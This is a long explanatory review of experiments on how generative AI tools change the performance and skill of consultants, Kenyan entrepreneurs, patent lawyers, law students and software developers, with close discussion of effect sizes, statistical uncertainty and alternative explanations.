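Wrong answers can get good marks if they read well. In the clothing case, one set of graders judged how coherent and persuasive each memo was, without being told which brand was right. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and GPT-4 raised the score by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 would therefore have scored about 7, higher than the 6.0 average for correct memos written without AI.

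The exact figures are uncertain because only about 20 consultants without AI got the answer wrong, and using AI changed which consultants got it wrong. But without a separate check of whether consultants chose the right brand, the graders would have recorded the AI as an improvement.

Few of the other trials had such a check. Noy and Zhang decided against requiring precise facts in their tasks because they thought it would make the tasks artificial or fact-checking too expensive. Their trial therefore could not show whether weak writers left more invented claims in their work than strong ones did.

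Polished writing doesn't explain every gain, though. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had specialists in shoe design regrade the answers to all 18 questions, the benefit of GPT-4 was slightly larger than in the original grading. Correcting for spelling and grammar mistakes also made little difference.

Even the weaker performers in most of these trials were fairly strong. BCG hires about 1% of applicants, and the writers in Noy and Zhang's trial had worked in their occupations for ten years on average. Someone in the bottom half of such a group may still notice advice that would mislead a beginner. Cruces and colleagues used a sample closer to the general public, but participants needed a computer, and about a third of the eligible people dropped out before the end. The people least able to cope with the task may have been among them.

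Finally, people doing a single assignment don't have time to discover which of the AI's answers cause trouble later, or to become careless about checking them. A single assignment also leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. Noy and Zhang's participants rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 during the experiment, but two weeks later those who used it in their jobs rated it 3.7. About a third of those who didn't use it said it wasn't useful for their work, mostly because it lacked specific knowledge of things like their customers and products.

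## Business advice for entrepreneurs in Kenya: strong businesses gain and weak ones lose

Small business owners rarely get an assignment as clear as the ones in those trials. They have to work out what is wrong, ask about it, choose among the answers and take the loss if they choose badly. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice under these conditions in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomized trial with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, published in *Management Science*. They found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But the AI worsened results by nearly 10% for businesses that had been doing badly, and may have improved them by over 15% for those that had been doing well. This is probably the clearest example so far of an assistant that harms the weaker group.

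### An adviser on WhatsApp

Starting in May 2023, the researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements for a paid survey, which didn't mention AI. To enter the trial, people had to run a business, complete three surveys and pass basic attention checks. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most businesses had no employees, and the median monthly profit was 14,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $90. Many participants sold food or clothes, and others farmed or ran internet cafés.

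The researchers randomly assigned 322 entrepreneurs to the AI and 318 to a comparison group. They randomized separately for men and women and for each quarter of the performance ranking, so both groups had a similar mix of strong and weak businesses.

The AI group could send questions to GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a mentor for Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest family, friends or a "chama" (an informal savings group) instead of venture capital. Each answer contained three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. In a short training session, owners were told to describe their situation in detail, and warned that the advice might be wrong and that they should think before using it.

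The comparison group got business training guides from the International Labour Organization and regular reminders to read them. Earlier research had found that such guides make almost no difference, and hardly anyone in the trial mentioned them when describing changes to their business. The guides served as a placebo, because when both groups got some help, people with the AI had less reason to report good results just to please the researchers. The comparison group couldn't use the assistant but could still use ChatGPT, which 36% of all participants had already been using at least once a week.

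After the AI group got access, the researchers surveyed everyone four more times over about two months, ending in early November 2023. About 97% of participants completed every survey.

Each survey asked for four figures: revenue and profit over the past 7 days and over the past 30 days. To stop a few very large businesses from dominating the results, the researchers capped each figure at its 99th percentile. They then combined the four into an index:

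$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{x_k - \bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is one of a business's four figures, and $\bar{x}_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that figure in the comparison group. A business with revenue 1 SD above the mean and profit 0.5 SD above the mean in both periods scores 0.75. Using four measurements instead of one reduces noise, which is considerable when income changes from week to week.

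### The average hides a loss and a possible gain

To see who gained, the researchers calculated the same index from the three surveys before the trial and split the businesses at the median. "Low performers" are the half that had been earning less. The percentages and p-values in this table come from the published version. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the AI had no effect. The corrected p-values account for the fact that running four tests makes a chance finding more likely. The effects in SDs come from a working paper, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, which gives 95% confidence intervals.

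| | Published effect | p-value (corrected) | Working-paper effect in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.32) | +0.05 (−0.06 to +0.16) |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 (0.02) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| High performers | Over 15% better | 0.07 (0.09) | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.38) |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 SD | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.27 (+0.06 to +0.48) |

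(The working paper prints the lower end of the last interval as −0.06. This is almost certainly a sign error, because the standard error of 0.107 in its own results implies +0.06.)

The interval for the average effect runs from a loss of about 5% to a gain of about 14%, using the working paper's conversion from SDs to percentages. The average effect could therefore be zero, but the trial doesn't show that it is.

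The loss among low performers is statistically clear, but the gain among high performers is not. The estimated gain is larger than the loss but less precise, because incomes vary much more among successful businesses. There is strong evidence that the two halves responded differently. A cautious reading is that the AI harmed weak businesses and probably helped strong ones.

Average monthly profit in the whole sample rose from about 19,600 shillings before the trial to 25,800 during it, so a weak business could have earned more than before but less than it would have without the AI.

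The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The working paper put it at about 8%, but seems to have used the average business's income to convert both effects from SDs to percentages, because the two percentages are in exactly the same proportion as the two effects in SDs. If so, the loss is more than 8% of a weak business's income. The difference in effect between the stronger and weaker halves also shrank across versions of the study, from 0.27 SD in the working paper to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* and just over 0.20 in the published version.

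### Does the loss survive closer checks?

Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find one that seems to lose. To guard against this, Otis and colleagues publicly registered their plan in August 2023, before the first survey that could show an effect. They planned to split the results by business performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only performance made a clear difference, and it still did after they corrected for testing all three (p = 0.03).

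The plan was less specific about how to divide strong businesses from weak ones, and the researchers describe the median split as what they did "in practice". This split groups businesses just below the median with the weakest in the sample, so it can't show where the effect changes from harmful to helpful, or whether most of the harm falls on the very weakest. But the pattern doesn't seem to depend entirely on where the line was drawn. The researchers also used machine learning to sort businesses by predicted effect. The half with lower predictions lost 0.27 SD, and the other half gained 0.35 SD. The share of high performers was 34 percentage points higher in the half that gained.

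The choice of scale matters more. Otis and colleagues registered four versions of the index. Two used plain shillings, with different limits on extreme values, and both show a clear loss for low performers and a clear difference between the halves. The other two used a scale similar to a logarithm, which is closer to measuring proportional changes. With the same cap on extreme values as in the main analysis, chance could explain both of the working paper's estimates on this scale. The estimate for low performers was −0.10 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.18, and the difference between the halves was 0.14, with a margin of about 0.23.

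The researchers reject the log-like scale because its results depend on the unit of measurement and on how many businesses report zero. Only about 1% of answers were zeros, but the scale put them more than 5 standard deviations below the mean, so they have an outsized influence. This is a good reason to prefer the figures in shillings, but two of the four registered versions still only point in the same direction as the main result without confirming it.

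The owners reported all the revenue and profit figures themselves, and nobody checked them against accounts. Owners may misremember, but random mistakes are more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. Owners who wanted to please the researchers would have made the AI look better, so this can't easily explain a loss. The AI might also have led owners to keep better records and then report lower but more accurate profits, but the trial found no clear change in a set of 16 management practices that included recording sales and expenses.

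Regression to the mean can't explain the split either, because each half has its own randomly chosen comparison group. Strong businesses in the trial are also unlikely to have taken customers from weak ones, since the participants were spread across 44 of Kenya's 47 counties.

### Similar questions and advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues had every message, so they could check whether weak businesses did worse because their owners asked less, asked badly or got poorer answers. Low performers sent an average of 19 messages (median 9) and high performers 16 (median 8). Their questions were about equally long and covered similar topics, such as finding customers, managing money and starting something new. The assistant gave low performers an average of 22 suggestions and high performers 27, again on similar topics.

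As a finer test, Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from the text of an entrepreneur's questions whether they were a low or a high performer. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. A model trained on the AI's answers did no better. This is fairly good evidence that the two groups' conversations were similar in content, though such a model might not detect a small difference in how useful the advice was.

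Both groups acted on the AI's advice. In the later surveys, owners described recent changes to their businesses, and a word was about 3 percentage points more likely to appear in an owner's descriptions if the AI had used it when advising that owner. This comparison controls for whether the owner had used the word in a question.

Low and high performers made different kinds of changes. Low performers with the AI were 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising than low performers without it. High performers showed no such increase. About 11% of high performers with the AI mentioned it without being asked when describing their changes, compared with fewer than 1% of those without it. They also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests that their changes were more specific. One started renting out gaming accessories in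 an internet café, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

The researchers conclude that low performers picked generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, while high performers picked ideas that did. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), an article for managers, they attribute the harm to a lack of judgment. A price cut that brings in no new customers reduces revenue, and advertising costs money even when it fails. The results fit this account, since low performers' losses were larger for profit (0.11 to 0.12 SD) than for revenue (0.06 to 0.07 SD).

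But discounts and advertising can't be harmful in general. Without the AI, 55% of high performers mentioned them, compared with 41% of low performers. The AI raised the low performers' share to about 53%, close to that of the high performers, yet they still did worse. The explanation therefore holds only if these measures were wrong for these particular businesses or the owners carried them out badly, and the trial didn't measure either.

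The researchers also describe the text analysis as exploratory. They had registered seven other possible explanations, including time management and use of technology, and none showed a consistent pattern. The owners' choices are the best available explanation, but the researchers didn't assign some owners to cut prices and others to rent out gaming accessories, so the effect of those choices on profit remains an inference.

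### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

Two of the published conversations show such choices. In the first, a milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The AI suggested explaining the increase openly, adding small gifts, and offering smaller quantities or bulk discounts. The seller then asked what else to sell. The AI listed five ideas, and the seller chose other dairy products and tried cheese and yogurt.

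The seller soon reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The AI recommended trade shows, customer surveys and free samples. When the seller later said that yogurt hadn't worked, the AI gave a new list that began with making cheese. The seller chose the third item, milk-based desserts. Throughout the conversation, the seller mostly described a problem and picked one of the AI's numbered suggestions, without questioning whether it was affordable or likely to sell.

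The second owner, from the stronger half, ran a fast-food stall that had many competitors beside a minibus terminus. The AI suggested adding unusual dishes, starting a loyalty program and sponsoring community events. The owner objected that new dishes would raise costs and drive away low- and middle-income customers, and that community events could be expensive. The AI then suggested cheaper versions, such as using affordable local ingredients and paper punch cards. When it later recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner pointed out that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not reflect everyday demand.

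The owner eventually tried a special menu, reported that the returns were "quite fair", and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The AI advised introducing one dish at a time. The advice became more specific because the owner supplied knowledge that the AI lacked.

Neither conversation proves that the AI caused what happened next. The milk seller was already in trouble and might have tried yogurt anyway. But both conversations show that the assistant could produce ideas that sounded plausible for any shop, and left its users to judge which ones would fail at their own.

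### An earlier explanation that the researchers dropped

Some accounts of the trial give a different cause. In a February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues proposed that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. ICTworks' *Wow! ChatGPT Business Advice Helps High-Performing Kenyan Entrepreneurs* (2024) repeated this explanation in June. By August, Klinger (2024) had told readers in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised* that the interpretation had "evolved significantly" and directed them to the new version.

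The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If weak businesses brought harder problems, a more capable model might have been enough to help them. If they chose badly from a mixed list, a better model would help only if it offered fewer bad ideas or better judged which ones suited the business. The later analysis of questions and answers supports the second explanation. But the same researchers interpreted the same conversations in two ways within a few months, so the explanation deserves less confidence than the result.

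### Weak businesses and unskilled owners

Income, like education, is an indirect measure of skill, since a capable owner with a poor location or little money would count as a low performer. Strong businesses may also have been better able to afford the changes that worked, such as new equipment or more stock. The results are therefore direct evidence about struggling businesses, and they apply to novices only if poor performance mostly reflects poor judgment.

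Two months is also a short time for judging business advice. Advertising and discounts cost money immediately and may bring in customers later, so some of the loss could be temporary. The loss could also grow if owners keep following bad advice. The trial took place in 2023, when few competitors were likely to be using AI. Otis and colleagues point out that if many businesses received similar advice, they might all improve, or they might compete more on price and earn less.

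Such a tool would still attract aid organizations and governments because of its possible gains. An improvement of 15% would match the 10% to 15% that some programs with human mentors and trainers achieve, and those programs usually cost hundreds of dollars per person. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the assistant, once built, costs only a few dollars per participant. He said there is some evidence that adding human coaches can help people use AI advice well, and that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting the overwhelming majority. This trial didn't test coaching. It included a warning that the advice could be wrong, but low performers still did worse.

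## Patent lawyers: better drafts for all, better judgment only for seniors

The Kenyan business owners had their AI assistant until the trial ended, so the trial couldn't show how well they would manage without it. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested the same patent lawyers with and without an AI writing tool. The lawyers had the tool for three months and then corrected a flawed document without it. They wrote better drafts with the tool, and junior lawyers improved most. On the correction task, however, only the senior lawyers did better on average than colleagues who had never had the tool.

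A patent application describes an invention and sets out "claims", which define what the patent protects. A single word can narrow that protection unnecessarily, such as calling a part "essential". Patent lawyers call such words "patent profanity" and look for them in each other's drafts. Learning to write claims that hold up in court takes years of supervised practice.

Under 2024 guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office, lawyers who use AI must check the accuracy of what they submit, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Law firms therefore need people who can find the mistakes in AI-written drafts.

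### Three months with a Google writing tool

Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper, describes the trial's design. The researchers invited 24 US law firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. The firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introduction and entered the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 90 to the AI group and 43 to the comparison group, randomizing separately among the more and less experienced lawyers within each firm. All participants received their usual contract rate for time spent on the trial's tasks.

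The AI group used InFlow, an unreleased tool from Google Labs. It could rewrite a selected passage, add text that fitted the context, comment on a draft as an editor or expert would, and look for inconsistencies. During the trial, which ran from May 2025 to February 2026, Google updated the tool several times and moved its chat function to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison group used their existing legal software and got InFlow only after the three months ended.

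The lawyers had three tasks. About 10 days after starting, each received an inventor's notes and drawings for an imaginary invention and had two hours to write five to seven claims and a description. After about 90 days, they did the same for a harder invention. They also "redlined" an AI-generated draft patent full of errors of substance and style, marking corrections and comments directly on the text. They had to correct the title, background, summary and claims, among other parts, and list 5 to 10 strengths and weaknesses. They could not use AI for the redlining.

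Six lawyers from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used AI. For each submission, two randomly chosen graders gave scores from 1 to 5 on whether it would hold up in court, whether it was technically accurate, complete and clear, and whether its claims were as broad and flexible as the rules allow. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.59, so they often disagreed, though slightly less than the graders in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment.

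| Task | Who could use AI | Finished, AI group (of 90) | Finished, comparison group (of 43) | Effect of having had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | AI group | 70 | 35 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft, day 90 | AI group | 67 | 31 | +0.38 SD |
| Review, day 90 | Nobody | 62 | 29 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

Autor and colleagues divided the lawyers by years of experience rather than tested skill, counting those with at least seven years as senior and the rest as junior. A junior could have been drafting patents for six years, so the junior group includes people whom most other trials would call experienced.

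### Junior lawyers' drafts improved most

According to Google's account of the trial, a gain of 0.34 SD would move a lawyer up about 10 places in a ranking of 100 people from the comparison group. Both seniors and juniors wrote better drafts with the tool, and juniors gained more. The same pattern appeared among the support agents, the professional writers and the law students in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz). However, GPT-4 improved the quality of the students' work only slightly and inconsistently.

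The gain at 90 days was hardly larger than the gain at 10 days, as one would expect if the tool itself supplied most of the improvement. The second invention was harder, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The tools are still improving. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones, according to current and former in-house lawyers at Google and Meta. If AI takes over more of the drafting, checking its work will become a larger part of the lawyer's job, and the review task will become the more important of the two tests.

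### Only seniors did better without the tool

Seniors who had used the AI for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on the review than seniors who had not. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 33rd place. Juniors who had used the AI scored about the same on average as other juniors.

A single average would have hidden the difference between juniors and seniors. Of the 91 lawyers who did the review, 24 were juniors and 67 were seniors. If the effect on juniors was zero, the average effect on all 91 would have been about 0.33 SD, almost the same as the gain in drafting. A reader who saw only these averages would have concluded that AI improves both drafts and judgment.

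The senior result is encouraging because many people expect skills to fade when an AI does part of the work, but better judgment is not the only possible explanation. The seniors in the AI group had spent three months reading and correcting AI-generated text, and the test document was also AI-generated. They may have learned to recognize the kinds of mistakes an AI makes, which is a useful but narrower skill. The draft and the review on day 90 also shared a four-hour limit, so anyone whose AI helped them finish the draft early could have spent longer on the review.

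The choice of task may have favored seniors too. The researchers describe the review as close to the judgment work that senior lawyers normally do without AI. Juniors spend their early years learning to draft, and the trial had no drafting task that everyone did without the tool. Using the tool may have helped or harmed the juniors' own drafting in a way the review did not pick up.

### Juniors' scores spread in both directions

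The juniors' unchanged average seems to combine gains and losses. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko write that the scores of juniors who had used AI were "splitting into more strong scores and more low scores".

If this pattern is real, the AI must have made some juniors worse at reviewing, even though nobody can say which ones. Suppose that 20 out of 100 juniors would score below 2.5 if they had never used the AI, and 35 would score below 2.5 after using it. Even if the original 20 are all among the 35, another 15 people must have fallen below 2.5 because of the AI. In general, for any score $t$,

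$$\text{share harmed} \ge F_1(t) - F_0(t)$$

where $F_1(t)$ is the share of people who score below $t$ after using the AI and $F_0(t)$ is the share who would score below $t$ without having used it. The same reasoning applies at the top. If more juniors score above 4 after using the AI, it must have helped some of them. A researcher who stopped after splitting the lawyers by seniority would have concluded that the tool made no difference to juniors.

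The formula gives only the minimum share of juniors the AI harmed. If the AI lifted some juniors out of the bottom group while pushing others into it, the actual share would be larger than the difference between the two shares.

The split may not be real, because Park reports that only 7 of the 24 juniors who did the review were in the comparison group. In a group that small, one unusual person can noticeably change the distribution of scores. A small group also tends to span a narrower range of scores than a larger one. Seven people drawn from a bell-shaped distribution span about 2.7 SD on average from lowest to highest, while 17 people span about 3.6 SD. A chart would therefore tend to show more very low and very high scores among the 17 AI users even if the AI had no effect. The split is weak evidence that AI harmed anyone, but it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

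It is also unclear what would separate the juniors who gained from those who lost. Perhaps some questioned the tool's suggestions and learned from the answers, while others accepted text they couldn't yet judge. This would resemble the explanation for the Kenyan results, where both groups got similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. But only 17 juniors used the AI, too few to compare these two kinds of user.

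### "A performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer"

Summing up the results in written answers to Fortune, Autor said that only lawyers who "already had foundational mental models" were able to improve their underlying skills (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*). On this view, an experienced lawyer knows why a claim should have a certain form and can learn from the points where the AI's version differs, while a beginner has nothing to compare it with. Autor also warned young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence".

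The first half of the phrase is fair if "equalizer" means that the AI narrowed the gap in drafting, not that it closed it. The second half claims more than the data support. The point estimates show a wider gap in unassisted performance, because seniors gained and juniors on average did not. But the juniors' average has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 SD in either direction, so the true effect could be a gain as large as the seniors' or a serious loss. The senior estimate isn't very precise either. A simple comparison of 45 seniors with the AI and 22 without it would have a margin of error of about 0.5 SD, although adjusting for differences between lawyers could reduce it.

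The mental-model explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The trial sorted lawyers by years of experience, and seniors differ from juniors in other ways, such as how much reviewing they normally do. The split among juniors also casts doubt on the claim that only seniors' judgment improved. If more juniors got strong scores after using the AI, some lawyers with less than seven years of experience did improve. They may have been the ones who already had good mental models, but testing that would require measuring each lawyer's understanding before the trial.

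The original plan would have come closer to providing one. In May 2025, Autor (2025) registered the trial as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, with up to 350 participants and a review task in both rounds, three months apart. In the end, 133 people took part, and they did the review task only in the second round. An early review score would have shown whether the few juniors in the comparison group were unusually good or bad reviewers to begin with, and whether juniors with the AI were getting worse or just not improving.

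The researchers made the AI group twice as large as the comparison group, according to Autor's registration, partly because recruitment was hard and partly because of Google's "product user acquisition goals". An even split of the same 24 juniors would have put about 12 in each group. The public plan mentions junior and expert lawyers but gives no cutoff between them. The seven-year cutoff follows industry practice, on the advice of Google's in-house lawyers, but the random assignment balanced the groups around each firm's median experience. The two groups of juniors therefore had less protection against a chance imbalance than the full groups.

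Google ran the trial, paid its direct costs and employs six of the seven authors. The seventh, Autor, is an MIT economist and a visiting fellow at Google. The participating firms also get work from Google. Google's representatives described the paper to Fortune as independent research that Autor did during the fellowship. Blind grading by an outside firm gives some protection against bias. Google also has little reason to invent the finding that its tool taught juniors nothing, so its involvement is more of a concern for the favorable findings about drafts and seniors.

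Almost a third of the lawyers dropped out before the review. Nearly the same share finished in both groups (69% with the AI and 67% without it), which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. Three months is also a short part of a legal career. Juniors might catch up later, or those who relied on the tool might fall further behind as their work gets harder.

### Law students who used AI early did better later

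A trial at the University of Minnesota had a more hopeful result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026, the law professors Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested about 100 second- and third-year law students. Students who used AI to study some legal materials were later better at applying them alone than those who studied without it, although the professors had expected, and publicly registered, the opposite.

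Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four stages of the experiment, which took about three hours in total. First, students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar topic (restrictions that stay attached to an object when someone sells it) and write a memo explaining the rule. Half of them, chosen at random, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Next, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. They then had an hour to apply the rule to a new client's problem, again without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise this second memo with Gemini.

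Students with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished them faster. They also wrote better second memos, when they no longer had AI. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the advantage on the second memo disappears once the analysis adjusts for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that they carried this understanding over to the second memo.

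The advantage may have a simpler explanation. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI had better notes, which the AI had helped write. Better notes would also produce an advantage that disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of understanding because students had no notes to consult. Early use of AI did not reduce comprehension, which is good news but a weaker result than an improvement.

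The Minnesota result is compatible with the one for junior patent lawyers because the two trials tested different things. The Minnesota students applied a rule they had studied with AI an hour or two earlier, much as the Argentine participants answered questions about a business problem the AI had just diagnosed. The patent lawyers had to use a general skill on a new document after three months. Someone can learn more about one topic from an AI's explanation and still get less practice at working through such topics alone. Schwarcz considers this loss of practice the greater risk, but told the American Arbitration Association that there are still no data on it. He remains cautious about letting first-year students use AI too early.

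The instructions may also have helped. The researchers told students to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, so the trial tested careful use of AI. Students in a hurry might skip those steps. The reported benefit is also an average across students who were all new to the topic, and it could hide differences between strong and weak ones.

The last stage did reveal such a difference. When everyone revised their second memo with AI, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones often got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer, but calls this speculation. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern. Every student used AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to show how much worse the strongest memos would have gotten without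 it.

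## Coding assistants: who produces more and who learns less

Programmers, like patent lawyers, can get finished work from an AI without learning how to do that work themselves. Most professional code passes through software that logs every change, so researchers can measure the output of thousands of developers at once, but their results disagree about who gains most. In company trials, less experienced developers seem to have gained more, while in a larger study of public code, only experienced developers clearly produced more. None of these studies shows that AI made novices less productive. The clearest evidence of harm comes from a small randomized trial that tested what people had learned.

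### In company trials, newer developers seem to gain more

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomized trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. When the trials ran, between September 2022 and December 2023, Copilot was a kind of autocomplete that suggested code as a developer typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a set of changes, such as a new feature, that colleagues review before it becomes part of the product.

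Many developers who could use Copilot didn't. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two more emails the following February to raise this to 42.5%. Comparing everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't would therefore understate what the tool does for people who use it. The researchers corrected for this with a method called instrumental variables, which in its simplest form is a division:

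$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{output of invited} - \text{output of others}}{\text{share of invited who use it} - \text{share of others who use it}}$$

Suppose developers invited to use a tool produce 4% more than uninvited developers, and 40% of the invited group use it while none of the uninvited group do. If the invitation made no difference to the 60% who ignored it, the users must have gained 10% on average. This estimate applies only to developers who took up the tool because they were invited, and they may differ from those who ignored the invitation.

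Using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26% on average (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

Microsoft was also the only company with data on experience. Cui and colleagues split its developers at the median separately by time at the company, job level and number of pull requests completed before the trial. In each pair of figures below, the less experienced or less productive group comes first. The p-values test the difference between the two groups.

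| Microsoft developers split by | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | p-value | Effect of being offered Copilot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | +39% and +13% | 0.21 | +15% and −5% | Below 0.005 |
| Job level | +40% and +7% | 0.13 | +13% and −8% | Below 0.005 |
| Earlier output | +33% and +24% | 0.65 | +11% and −3% | 0.01 |

Cui and colleagues write in their abstract that less experienced developers had "greater productivity gains". Every estimate points that way, but among people who used Copilot, chance could explain all three differences. The differences are clear only in the effect of being offered Copilot, which depends partly on how many people took up the offer. Newer employees were more likely to take it up (82% against 72% by the end of the study) and to keep using it.

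The negative figures for experienced developers are probably noise, at least in part, so they are weak evidence of a crossover in which experts lose. They cover the first 29 weeks, and only 44% of the invited developers had started using Copilot by the end of that period. If the offer of Copilot cut senior developers' output by 8%, those who accepted it must have lost roughly 18% or more. But the estimate for senior developers who used Copilot, which covers a longer period, is a gain of 7%.

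None of the three splits measures skill directly. Median tenure at Microsoft was between two and four years, so someone who had programmed elsewhere for 20 years could count as new. Earlier output is the closest to baseline skill, although senior managers may complete few pull requests because they spend less time coding. This split shows the smallest difference among users.

Developers who produce more code may produce worse code. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10% among Copilot users. Both new and experienced developers there got their code to build (turn into a working program) about as often as before. At Accenture, however, the share of builds that succeeded fell by about 17%.

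### In public code, only experienced developers clearly produce more

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, found nearly the reverse. It analyzed more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes to a project) by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the US and 60,000 were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. All had contributed to open-source Python projects.

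Developers rarely mark which code an AI wrote, so the researchers trained a classifier to detect it. They started with functions (blocks of code that each do one job) that people wrote in 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. Both functions in each pair did the same job, so the classifier had to tell them apart by coding style rather than purpose. On functions it had not seen before, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

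Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and they would distort the estimated share of AI-written code. An earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), gives the correction:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 34% of a country's functions, the estimated AI share is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%. The actual estimate for the US at the end of 2024 was 29%.

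The researchers then compared each US developer with themselves over time. The earlier version describes the regression:

$$\log(N_{iq} + 1) = \beta\,\hat{y}_{iq} + \eta_i + \tau_q + \varepsilon_{iq}$$

Here $N_{iq}$ is the number of commits by developer $i$ in quarter $q$, and $\hat{y}_{iq}$ is the estimated share of that developer's code written by AI. As in the customer support study, $\eta_i$ accounts for lasting differences between people and $\tau_q$ for changes that affect everyone. $\beta$ is positive if developers tend to make more commits in the quarters when they use more AI, beyond any general trend. In this study, though, the developers decided when to start using AI.

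An increase in the share of AI-written code from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. The rise was 6.2% for senior developers, but there was no statistically significant effect for early-career developers. Yet AI wrote about 37% of the code of people who had just joined GitHub, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Only the senior developers branched out more into unfamiliar software libraries (ready-made collections of code).

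In the 2025 version, the researchers noted that heavier use by less experienced programmers would, other things being equal, narrow the gap between junior and senior output. The later breakdown by experience showed the opposite, which is a good reason not to treat high usage as evidence of benefit. The researchers suspect that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but did not test this.

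### What the GitHub study cannot rule out

Comparing developers with themselves over time accounts for differences in talent, but not for changes in their circumstances. Someone who starts an exciting new project may write more code and also use AI more, even if the AI adds nothing to their output. If this happens more often among senior developers, it could produce the pattern that Daniotti and colleagues found.

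As a check, the 2025 version repeated the analysis with data from before 2022, when almost anything the classifier flagged was a false alarm. These false alarms did not significantly predict output, which suggests that the classifier wasn't just picking out the style of productive people. But with p-values between 0.05 and 0.22, the check is only mildly reassuring, and it can't rule out that an exciting new project increased both AI use and output. The researchers acknowledge that their design "is not optimized for identifying causal effects".

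The result for early-career developers is also inconclusive, because two problems could hide a real gain. Errors in estimating how much someone uses AI push the estimated effect toward zero, and these errors are larger for people who have written little code. Recent arrivals may also have used AI from their first day, which leaves no earlier period to compare.

Finally, commits measure activity, and a developer can split the same work into two commits or ten. The study also did not assess code quality. At most, the evidence suggests that the gap in output widened without anyone becoming less productive.

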